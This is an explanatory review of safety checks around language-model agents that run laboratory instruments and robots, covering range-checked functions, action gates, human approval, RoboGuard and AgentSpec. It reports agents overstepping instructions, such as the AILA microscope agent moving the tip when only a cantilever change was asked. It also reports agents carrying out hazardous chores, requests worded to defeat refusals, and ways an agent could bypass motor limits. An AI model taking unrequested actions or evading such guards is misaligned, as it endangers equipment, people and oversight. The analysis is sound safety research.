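Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EAA*, connected GPT-5 to an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source, a large research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The agent can move the sample, shift the lens that focuses the beam, and take scans. The functions that control the equipment test their inputs first. A simplified version, with invented limits, might look like this:

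```
def move_lens(z_mm):
    if not -210 <= z_mm <= -180:
        raise ValueError("z must be between -210 and -180 mm")
    lens_motor.move(z_mm)
```

If GPT-5 requests −150 mm, the function stops before it reaches the motor command, and the agent receives the error message and can try another value. Explaining why −150 mm is safe would make no difference, because the function takes only a number. Because the limit is written into the function, it also applies to other models and to separate agent programs, such as Claude Code, that can call the function through Du and colleagues' software.

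This protection works only if the agent has no other way to control the motor. An agent that can write and run its own Python might be able to send the motor command directly. Du and colleagues treat their Python and command-line tools as riskier than the rest, and by default a person must approve each use. The software can also run these tools in a container, which restricts their access to the computer's files and network.

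When the agent takes steps out of order, Du and colleagues' system warns it instead of blocking it. To focus the microscope, the agent is supposed to scan across a thin line, move the lens, take a new image, and repeat. In the real run, the first scan was so blurred that the line didn't show up as a peak, so the agent reasonably scanned again, which triggered the warning. A block would have wrongly stopped it. The model may ignore a warning, though, so one would be a poor choice for a step that could break something.

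The focusing run also shows how little a range check covers. The starting position of −200 mm was within the motor's range but useless for the measurement, and the agent visited eight positions before it settled on about −193.5 mm. Du and colleagues separately tested how accurately models read a marker's coordinates from an image. GPT-4o was off by 32 pixels on average and Gemini 3 Pro by fewer than 5. The function would usually accept either model's answer, because a scan 32 pixels from the target is usually still within the motor's range.

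Du and colleagues don't report how many requests the range checks refused, so the design is easier to assess than its performance.

### Three tests for each action

In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm at Peking University pours liquids and reads a balance and a water-quality meter. One of its tasks is to bring a solution to about pH 5. Before the arm moves, a gate applies three tests to the proposed action $a_t$ and the recorded state of the laboratory $s_t$:

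$$\Gamma(s_t, a_t) = \Gamma_{\text{intf}}(s_t, a_t) \land \Gamma_{\text{proc}}(s_t, a_t) \land \Gamma_{\text{phys}}(s_t, a_t)$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", so the action must pass all three.

- $\Gamma_{\text{intf}}$ tests whether the command is well formed. A pour with no destination would presumably fail.
- $\Gamma_{\text{proc}}$ tests whether the action fits the current point in the procedure. Wang and colleagues give the example of picking up the pH meter while the gripper still holds a test tube, which the gate blocks.
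- $\Gamma_{\text{phys}}$ tests whether the action is physically possible and any measurement makes sense. Pouring 30 g from a tube that contains 20 g should fail.

A refusal stops the action and returns a description of the violation, so the agent can plan again. The movement in the pH meter example would pass a range check on the arm, because every position is acceptable. It is wrong only because of what the gripper is holding.

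Wang and colleagues ran the pH 5 task with three language models and four versions of the agent. The simplest version chose actions without written reasoning, and the second used the ReAct pattern. The third had LabEvolver's full planning loop, and the fourth added lessons saved from earlier experiments. The table shows how many actions the gate refused.

| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-35B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reached pH 5 |
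|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| ReAct | 1 | 4 | 0 | Always |
| Full loop, no saved lessons | 2 | 15 | 1 | Always |
| Full loop with saved lessons | 0 | 2 | 0 | Always |

The paper's summary reports that LabEvolver reduced refusals by 60%. This figure compares ReAct's five refusals with LabEvolver's two, over what appear to be three runs each. The drop from 18 to 2 in the lower rows is larger, but 15 of those 18 refusals came from a single run with Qwen. The gate may have prevented 15 different mishaps in that run, or the model may have repeated one bad command 15 times.

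The refusals show that the agents proposed actions that broke the rules, especially with the weakest model. But the comparison doesn't include a run with the gate switched off, so it's unclear how many of those actions would have spilled or broken anything. A plan can also be bad without triggering any refusals, since DeepSeek's actions-only run had none and never reached the target.

The saved lessons include descriptions of blocked actions, so the agent can learn what the gate blocks. This is useful if it learns to put the test tube down first. But it could also drift towards mistakes that the gate doesn't check for, and the number of blocked actions would fall in both cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on human-written safety rules, which may not fit new kinds of failure.

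### One approval for a series of measurements

Liu and colleagues, from Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group in Toronto, built a longer chain of checks around an instrument that separates a mixture and measures the mass of its molecules. The agent had to find which of six oxidant systems produced the most of a particular dye. People had already prepared the 28 samples by hand, so the agent could start measurements but not chemical reactions.

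The agent drafts the limits for a campaign: its objective, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples it may use. A researcher approves this draft once and separately switches on agent execution. Each request to measure a sample then goes through the following stages:

1. Software around the model checks the request against the approved limits, the emergency stop and the execution switch.
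2. The records service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project. It creates an entry for the measurement before the request joins the queue.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer claims the instrument and checks the method, the queue and the instrument's state.
4. The software checks the instrument's status straight after submission, to catch a run that failed to start.

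The log entry comes before the run, so a failed measurement is still recorded. The system also saves every tool call with its result, and the agent cannot edit or delete these records. Someone can use the log to reconstruct who approved what and when, though it doesn't prevent a bad injection.

Within the approved limits, the agent can choose the next sample, interpret the data, repeat a failed measurement and end the campaign. It cannot approve a campaign or add an unregistered sample.

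All 12 refusals mentioned earlier came in the first 52 minutes. Three stopped the agent from queueing a sample that was already in the queue, and two stopped it from creating the same campaign twice. These faults would have wasted instrument time but endangered no one. Later, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

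The injection limit applied only to injections within the campaign. The agent had already made 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, so only 20 of its 31 injections counted towards the limit. The researcher had raised the limit from 20 to 30, which bypassed the approval step, but the increase turned out to be unnecessary.

The agent obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 samples and identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant. Permanganate gave more than ten times as much dye as any other system. It was also the best oxidant in a separate analysis of the same data, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product.

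Liu and colleagues then replayed the stored measurements to see how the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, would choose with fewer injections. With a limit of one or two injections it never found the best sample, with four it found it in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it found it in every campaign. It typically reached the best sample at about the seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one campaign with a limit of 28, enough for every sample, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st injection. If that pattern holds up, setting a generous limit for convenience also changes how the agent searches.

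### Unrequested movements of a microscope tip

Liu and colleagues' agent had a small set of fixed commands. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave their agent, AILA, more freedom. AILA reads the documentation for an atomic force microscope's software and writes Python code that controls the microscope. The microscope records a surface's shape by moving a very fine tip across it on a flexible arm called a cantilever.

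They tested it on 100 tasks, from simple settings to experiments that combined imaging, analysis and calculation, and ran each task three times. GPT-4o failed in 29% of its 300 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 51.6%, Llama 3.3 in 60.6% and GPT-3.5 in 66.6%. Current models write much better code, so these rates are a poor guide to how often they would fail.

GPT-4o's failures clustered in particular tasks. It succeeded in all three attempts on 65 tasks, and its roughly 87 failed attempts all came from the other 35, an average of about 2.5 per task. If that is typical, repeating a failed request will rarely succeed, and a laboratory can't rely on repetition as a check.

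Most of GPT-4o's errors were in its code. But in 5.7% of attempts, about 17 in total, it didn't follow its instructions properly. In one case the user asked it only to change the cantilever, and it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. In another it captured an image and calculated friction as instructed, then took further actions nobody had requested. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and observed it in other models too. The final answer was sometimes correct, so a score based only on answers would have missed the problem.

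To protect the microscope, Mandal and colleagues divided its functions into two groups. General operations include imaging, choosing an area and controlling the tip. Critical operations include laser alignment and factory calibration, where a small coding error could cause serious damage. They withheld the documentation for the critical group and instructed the model to write code only from the documentation it had.

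Withholding a manual differs from building a limit into a function. It makes a dangerous command less likely, but a model might remember the command from its training or guess its name, and the published description doesn't indicate that the microscope's software would then reject it. The reported test doesn't settle this because it covered a different restriction: AILA failed, as intended, when a user told it to install outside software. The protection also doesn't cover the most worrying case of sleepwalking, because moving the tip is a general operation.

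A gate could have caught that case by comparing actions with the task. For example, a request to change the cantilever could unlock only the commands needed for the change, and the tip would stay where it was until the user asked for a scan. Somebody would have to list the allowed commands for each kind of task, which would reduce the flexibility that makes a code-writing agent attractive.

### Permitted commands that go wrong

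A command can stay within every limit and still be wrong for the sample. In one of Mandal and colleagues' experiments, AILA measured friction on graphite while raising a setting that controls how hard the tip presses, from 0.2 to 1.2 volts. Graphite tolerated this, but a soft biological sample might not, and a limit designed to protect the microscope would still allow the same settings. A tighter limit for each material would help, as long as the software has the right material on record.

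That record may be wrong. LabEvolver's software uses a camera to identify the vessels and their positions, but acid and water look alike. One of its saved lessons is to start with about 8 g of acid when the pH is 7.74. If someone had filled the acid tube with a solution ten times as strong, the same pour would add ten times as much acid and still be well formed, correctly timed and physically possible.

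A faulty sensor can cause both the agent and the gate to make the same mistake. If LabEvolver's pH meter reads one unit too high and the target is pH 5, the agent will add acid until the meter shows 5. The true pH will then be 4, making the solution ten times as acidic as intended. The gate won't catch the error because it relies on the same reading.

Liu and colleagues partly addressed the problem of bad measurements by adding the same amount of a reference compound, acetanilide, to every sample. A missing acetanilide signal meant that something had gone wrong with that sample. The two samples without usable data lacked this signal, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers. In the replays, the rule for rejecting a weak signal was in the prompt, so the model had to apply it, although a few lines of code could have enforced it.

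Harm can also build up from steps that are individually harmless. In one of Du and colleagues' demonstrations, the agent scanned part of a specimen of dog lymph node cells four times, with steps of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 micrometres between points. The user limited the last three scans to 200 points along each side, and the agent complied by scanning a smaller area. For a step size $\Delta$, the number of points per unit area is $1/\Delta^2$:

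| Step (µm) | Points per µm² |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 25 |

If the beam spends the same time at each point, the last scan gives the tissue 100 times the average X-ray exposure of the first. Where all four scans overlap, the total exposure is 121 times that of the first. X-rays can damage biological samples, and a limit on points per side doesn't limit exposure, because a smaller scan packs the points more tightly. Du and colleagues report no damage, and the user had ordered these scans. To stop an agent that kept scanning the same spot, the software would need a running total of exposure for each area, like VERID's ledger for liquids.

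Laboratories often describe more mundane faults. Scientific American reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient running out can halt the robots overnight at the A-Lab in Berkeley. In Du and colleagues' demonstration, a hardware fault cut off the right-hand side of two images. Liu and colleagues lost two samples, apparently while transferring them by hand. None of these faults involved an out-of-range command. This is partly what one would expect if range checks work, because a refused command causes no damage to report.

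Published accounts may also underrepresent serious accidents. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (Leong et al., 2024), a review, compares these laboratories with other autonomous systems such as cars, and describes possible accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. The examples from the A-Lab and the two instrument projects are all at the mild end of that range.

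*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, lists toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry and materials science, but notes that the small amounts in use limit the scale of most incidents. Each reaction in Liu and colleagues' plate, for example, had a volume of 0.2 ml. If an operator loads only as much of a reagent as the experiment needs, no software error can make the machine use more. Small quantities offer less protection in biology, according to the review, because a released organism can multiply.

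Other equipment can detect hazards that the instrument's own sensors don't cover. In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe camera stations that detect fires, missing protective equipment and people who may be hurt. The infrared cameras provide information that a motor function doesn't have, but the system isn't a fully external check because it uses a vision-language model for its decisions.

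### What a person can judge before approving

Human approval could catch some of these faults, since a chemist may know that a sample is soft or that a colleague has changed the acid. How much it catches depends on what information the approver is given. ChemCrow's user had to answer yes or no without being shown the final procedure. Liu and colleagues' approval card lists the samples, the objective, the number of injections and the method, and the software has already confirmed that the instrument can run that method. The approver can therefore notice a wrong sample or too many injections. Because the agent writes the objective from the researcher's message, the researcher can also correct a misunderstanding. The card doesn't include a hazard assessment, which Liu and colleagues suggest adding.

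Approving a single motor command is harder. "Move the lens to −193.7 mm" means little unless the approver knows the current position and the reason for the move. A Python script contains more information, but the approver has to read it closely to find the one line that matters.

People are less likely to read approval requests closely when the requests are frequent. Liu and colleagues' agent made 465 tool calls, mostly for harmless steps such as reading data. Approving them all at 20 seconds each would have taken more than two and a half hours. People also tend to miss rare faults more often than common ones, as in baggage screening, and someone who has clicked "approve" 200 times without finding a fault may stop looking.

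A reviewer can therefore catch more faults when asked to approve fewer calls. Suppose that 5 of the 465 calls are faulty and that 4 of those 5 are among 30 calls that start an injection. A person who reviews only the 30 and catches 90% of the faults among them will stop 3.6 faulty calls on average. Someone who reviews all 465 must catch at least 72% of the faults to do as well. Du and colleagues follow similar reasoning in requiring approval by default only for the Python and command-line tools. None of these projects measured how carefully people read the requests, so the best number of requests is unknown.

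Mandal and colleagues considered having a person review risky actions. They accept that this could have made the system more reliable, but decided against it because waiting for an answer would slow an otherwise automatic system. At the A-Lab, the robots send a graduate student an email and a Slack message when something has stopped, and the student logs in from bed and checks the cameras. These alerts are probably worth reading, but they come only after the rack has jammed or the sample has spilled.

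Stopping also isn't always safe, because a reaction that gives off heat will continue after the robot arm has halted. Liu and colleagues' emergency stop blocks new injections but doesn't interrupt one already under way, and they never used it during the campaign. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for laboratories that run unattended to validate their stop functions and to report each step's error rate and how the system recovered from failures.

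## Robots outside the laboratory

In kitchens, offices and warehouses, as in the laboratory, a language model proposes the robot's action and other software checks it. That software works mostly from a map or a camera image, because the usual dangers are a collision, a fall, a fire or a broken object.

### SayCan: what the robot can do now

SayCan, from 2022, is an early example. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected Google's language model PaLM to a wheeled robot with one arm, which had a repertoire of short skills such as "pick up the sponge". PaLM did not write a plan freely. It scored each skill's label by how well it continued the user's request. A second network, trained on the robot's successes and failures, looked at the camera image and estimated the chance that the robot would complete that skill from where it stood. The robot then carried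 out the skill with the highest product:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\text{success} \mid \text{state}, \pi) \times p(\pi \mid \text{request})$$

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and asks for help, and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | PaLM's preference | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
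| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

PaLM alone would have the robot try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. The product is highest for "find a sponge", so the robot does that instead. Once the robot is facing the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and that skill then scores highest. The cycle ends when "done" gets the highest score.

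On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, compared with 67% without the success estimate. The estimate helped most with 11 requests that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. It raised the number of correct plans for these requests from two to seven. The robot completed 74% of all 101 requests in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one.

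SayCan checks feasibility outside the language model but doesn't require a minimum chance of success. It compares the skills' combined scores only with one another, so if every skill is unlikely to succeed, the robot still attempts the one with the highest score. A minimum would have prevented this. The estimated chance of success can also be wrong, and Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of the system's errors to it.

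The estimate also does not cover safety. The people who labelled the training videos judged whether the robot had done what it was told. A robot that can reliably put a can on a stove would get a high score for doing so even if the burner were on.

### Hazardous chores without a guard

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how agents handle such requests. The researchers wrote 750 tasks for a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous, and gave them to nine agent designs running on GPT-4. The main test used 300 hazardous tasks that spelled out what to do, with 300 safe tasks of similar length as a control.

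ReAct, the thought-and-action pattern that ChemCrow also uses, had the highest refusal rate, at 10%. Six of the nine designs had a refusal rate of zero in the results table. The most harmful agent carried out 69% of the hazardous tasks, according to GPT-4's evaluation of its plans.

Some agents did little harm because they were incompetent. CoELA carried out 9% to 16% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the scoring method, but only a third of the steps it planned could run at all. To separate caution from clumsiness, Yin and colleagues let $\theta$ be the agent's success rate on safe tasks and $\alpha$ the chance that it notices a danger and avoids it. Among the tasks that the agent doesn't refuse,

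$$P(\text{success on a hazardous task}) = \theta(1-\alpha)$$

If an agent completes 60% of safe tasks and 45% of hazardous ones, then $1-\alpha = 0.45/0.60$, so $\alpha$ is 25%. On this model, it deliberately fails 15% of the hazardous tasks ($0.60 \times 0.25$) and fails another 40% through inability. The calculation assumes that the safe and hazardous tasks are equally difficult, which Yin and colleagues checked only roughly, by comparing the number of steps. In all nine designs, failure through inability was more common than refusal and deliberate failure combined, so an upgrade that improves planning could make an agent more dangerous.

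The wording of a request made a large difference. Yin and colleagues also described the same hazards at four levels of abstraction. The most concrete version of one task was to put eggs in a microwave and turn it on, and the most abstract was "causing harm to property". ReAct refused 19% of the most concrete versions and 48% of the most abstract. GPT-4 seems to have been more likely to refuse a request that mentioned harm than one that described an action that would cause it. This is a problem in a household robot, because someone who asks it to heat eggs probably doesn't know that they can burst.

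Yin and colleagues did not mention safety in their prompts, so a developer who did might get better results. However, the safeguard they tried was largely ineffective. They had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and stop the run if the step looked unsafe. This check blocked some hazardous tasks but also many safe ones, and it made almost no difference on longer tasks where the danger lay in timing. One such task required the robot to turn off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on. Turning on a burner is an ordinary step in cooking, and the fault lies in failing to turn it off afterward.

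GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models also fail to act on some of what they know. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), Gemini 2.5 answered 92.5% of questions about household hazards correctly but dealt with only 60.1% of the hazards when it also had a chore to do. *SayDo* (2026) cites a report of models that refused a harmful instruction in chat but then complied with it while controlling a robot.

### RoboGuard: from a general rule to a place on the map

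In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) put a safety check between the planner and the motors. Their robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle that explores offices and car parks. As it drives, it maps the regions it can enter and the objects it has seen, and links each object to the region where the robot can reach it. A GPT-4o planner turns the user's request into calls such as `goto(corridor_1)`.

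The guard, RoboGuard, starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A separate copy of GPT-4o reads these rules, the list of robot functions and the current map. It never sees the user's request, so a clever story can't talk it round. For each rule it writes restrictions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. Four symbols are enough here:

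- $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step"
- $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some later point"
- $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step"
- $!$ means "not"

Take a map with a corridor, an office and a loading bay where the robot has seen a forklift. The rule about hazardous areas might become

$$\mathbf{G}(!\,\texttt{goto(loading\_bay\_1)})$$

or "never go to the loading bay". A user now asks whether a parcel has arrived, and the planner proposes to look in the bay and then in the office. Ordinary code converts the formula into a small state machine and feeds it the plan one action at a time.

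| Step | Proposed action | State of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto(corridor_1)` | No violation |
| 2 | `goto(loading_bay_1)` | Violated |
| 3 | `goto(office_1)` | Still violated |

The plan ends in a violated state, so the guard rejects it. The smallest repair would delete step 2 and let the robot look in the office. Ravichandran and colleagues say their method follows the proposed plan as closely as safety allows, as this repair would. However, their published algorithm returns an acceptable plan unchanged and replaces an unacceptable one with the safety restrictions. The restrictions specify only where the robot may not go, so the rest of the errand has to be planned again.

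The formula is also incomplete. In this robot's software, `inspect(forklift_1)` drives to the region where the forklift stands, and `map_region(loading_bay_1)` drives to the bay to look for new objects. A full translation has to forbid all three calls. Even then, the robot may cross the bay during a permitted call such as `goto(office_1)`, which takes the most efficient path. The path-finding software would need the same restriction.

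Temporal logic can also express the stove rule that defeated the step-by-step filter:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{on} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\text{off} \lor \mathbf{X}\,\text{off}))$$

The formula means that whenever the robot turns the burner on, it turns it off within the next two steps. A program that checks the whole plan against this formula will detect the missing step. However, the notation measures time only in steps, and a step might last two seconds or ten minutes. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the notation may be the wrong tool where the physics of motion matters.

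*RoboSafe* (2025) describes another guard for hazards of this kind. The guard reviews the steps already taken and makes the agent replan if it finds a violation. Without a guard, agents produced safe plans for only 10% of the long tasks in the paper.

### What RoboGuard stopped

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each worded ten ways, at three types of simulated site. They also tested ten safe tasks, such as finding a chair or checking whether a door was closed.

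| Request | Carried out without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe task | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, stated plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, worded to defeat the planner's refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |

The large fall from 92.3% to 2.3% is for deliberate misuse. The second row shows that the GPT-4o planner already refused nearly every plainly worded request. Most of those requests state an intention to hurt someone, whereas many of the household tasks in Yin and colleagues' main test just describe an action, which may explain why refusal rates there were 10% or less. Ravichandran and colleagues chose misuse as the worst case and didn't separately measure how often the guard stops a planner's mistakes when no one is trying to misuse it.

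On the physical robot, the guard stopped all 35 attempts at misuse, which had all succeeded without it, and again allowed all ten safe tasks. Ten tasks are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, and these ten were easy to tell from the harmful ones. Delivering a parcel to a person in a busy corridor would be a harder test because the robot has to approach somebody.

The designer can change the rules to suit the job. For a simulated disaster robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule, since the robot has to look for victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. The share of harmful requests the robot carried out fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, and it still completed all the safe tasks.

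### Errors the guard inherits

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of their procedure always satisfies the restrictions it was given, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not cover the earlier step in which GPT-4o writes those restrictions, so if GPT-4o omits one, the system will enforce only the others.

The remaining failures came from that translation. Some involved rules about timing, and others involved objects with two uses, such as a hammer that can serve as a tool or a weapon. The failure rate also depended heavily on how the model did the translation, even though the logic was identical. In the simulated office building, 4.3% of harmful requests got through when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before writing each formula, 12.8% when it wrote the formula directly, and 25.7% when it wrote the formula directly with more randomness in its output.

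Keeping the user's words away from the guard protects it from persuasion but doesn't give it knowledge that GPT-4o lacks. The planner and the guard run on the same model, so if one misses a hazard, the other is likely to miss it too. A designer could reduce this risk by marking known hazards on the map by hand.

LabGuard's model finishes translating before the robot starts, but RoboGuard's model has to write new restrictions as the map changes, because the map isn't known in advance. There may be nobody to read them at that point. In one run on the real robot, the map contained no people at first and the guard imposed no restrictions. When the robot detected a person, the guard added a restriction that kept the robot away. If the camera software had missed that person, GPT-4o would have had no basis for writing the restriction. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map among their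 requirements.

### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, response

With AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues let people write the rules directly in a small language. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. This one protects objects from spilled liquid:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Suppose the agent plans to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour the water on it. The first four steps don't trigger the rule. Before the fifth, the program looks for the laptop on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, doesn't find it and stops the run. A houseplant is on the list, so the agent can water it.

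Because of the list, the rule errs toward refusing anything unfamiliar. If nobody has listed the garden pond, the rule will stop the robot from emptying a bucket into it. ChemCrow's explosives lookup seems to have done the reverse, treating a missing record as a sign of safety. For a household robot, a needless refusal is probably better than an unsafe action.

A rule can also trigger a request for the user's permission, a prepared action or a prompt for the language model to reconsider. In the last case, the model still makes the decision, and the external check determines only when the model checks itself.

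Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on hazardous tasks from Yin and colleagues' collection. Without it, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the tasks in each category, most often those involving breakage. With hand-written rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking a condition took about a millisecond, and runs lasted almost ten seconds on average.

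The result of zero is impressive, but its meaning is limited because the people who wrote the rules knew the types of hazard in the collection, and the tasks repeat the same patterns. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous cases, and the pouring rule alone covered 96. A real home has dangers that nobody has written a rule for, and this test can't measure how many.

The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote, which missed 29% of the unsafe cases, went wrong in instructive ways. A rule about lighted candles didn't check whether the agent was picking one up. Another was supposed to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, and it allowed a kettle full of wine. A vague guideline about pouring became a ban on all pouring, houseplants included. (The paper also gives 95.56%, its figure for precision, as the share of risky cases stopped, which can't be right if 29% got past.)

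The hand-written rule for self-driving cars adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking when another vehicle is within ten metres. o1's version brakes suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which might prevent a collision ahead but cause one behind.

These are translation errors like RoboGuard's, but they sit in a file that someone can correct before switching the robot on.

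### Distances and contents

Guards for moving robots have a large advantage over guards for chemistry because software can measure and calculate much of the danger. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) points out that the command "move forward" may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff. In this example, a sensor can detect the edge.

A program can then work out whether the robot has room to stop. If it travels at speed $v$, takes $t$ seconds to react and brakes at a rate $a$, it needs

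$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 1.4 metres. A gate can compare this stopping distance with the distance to the nearest person many times a second, without a language model or any information about why the robot is moving. The method can still fail, for example at a glass door or when a child runs out from behind a sofa.

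No comparable safeguard works for two clear liquids. A camera can measure the distance between two beakers to the millimetre but can't show that one holds acid and the other bleach. Before the liquids mix, there may be no gas or temperature rise for a sensor to detect, and once they have mixed, the reaction continues even if the robot stops.

Household hazards can also depend on what is inside something, such as eggs in a microwave or wine in a kettle, and o1's rule missed the wine for that reason. *CAPSafe* (2026) defines its household hazards by pairing an action with properties of the objects involved. A guard built that way can flag heating a flammable object, as long as it has the right property on record for that object.

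The record Yang and colleagues describe for LabGuard covers both the arm and the containers. On a real robot, joint sensors would measure the arm's position continuously, but whoever filled a container would usually supply the name of the substance in it.
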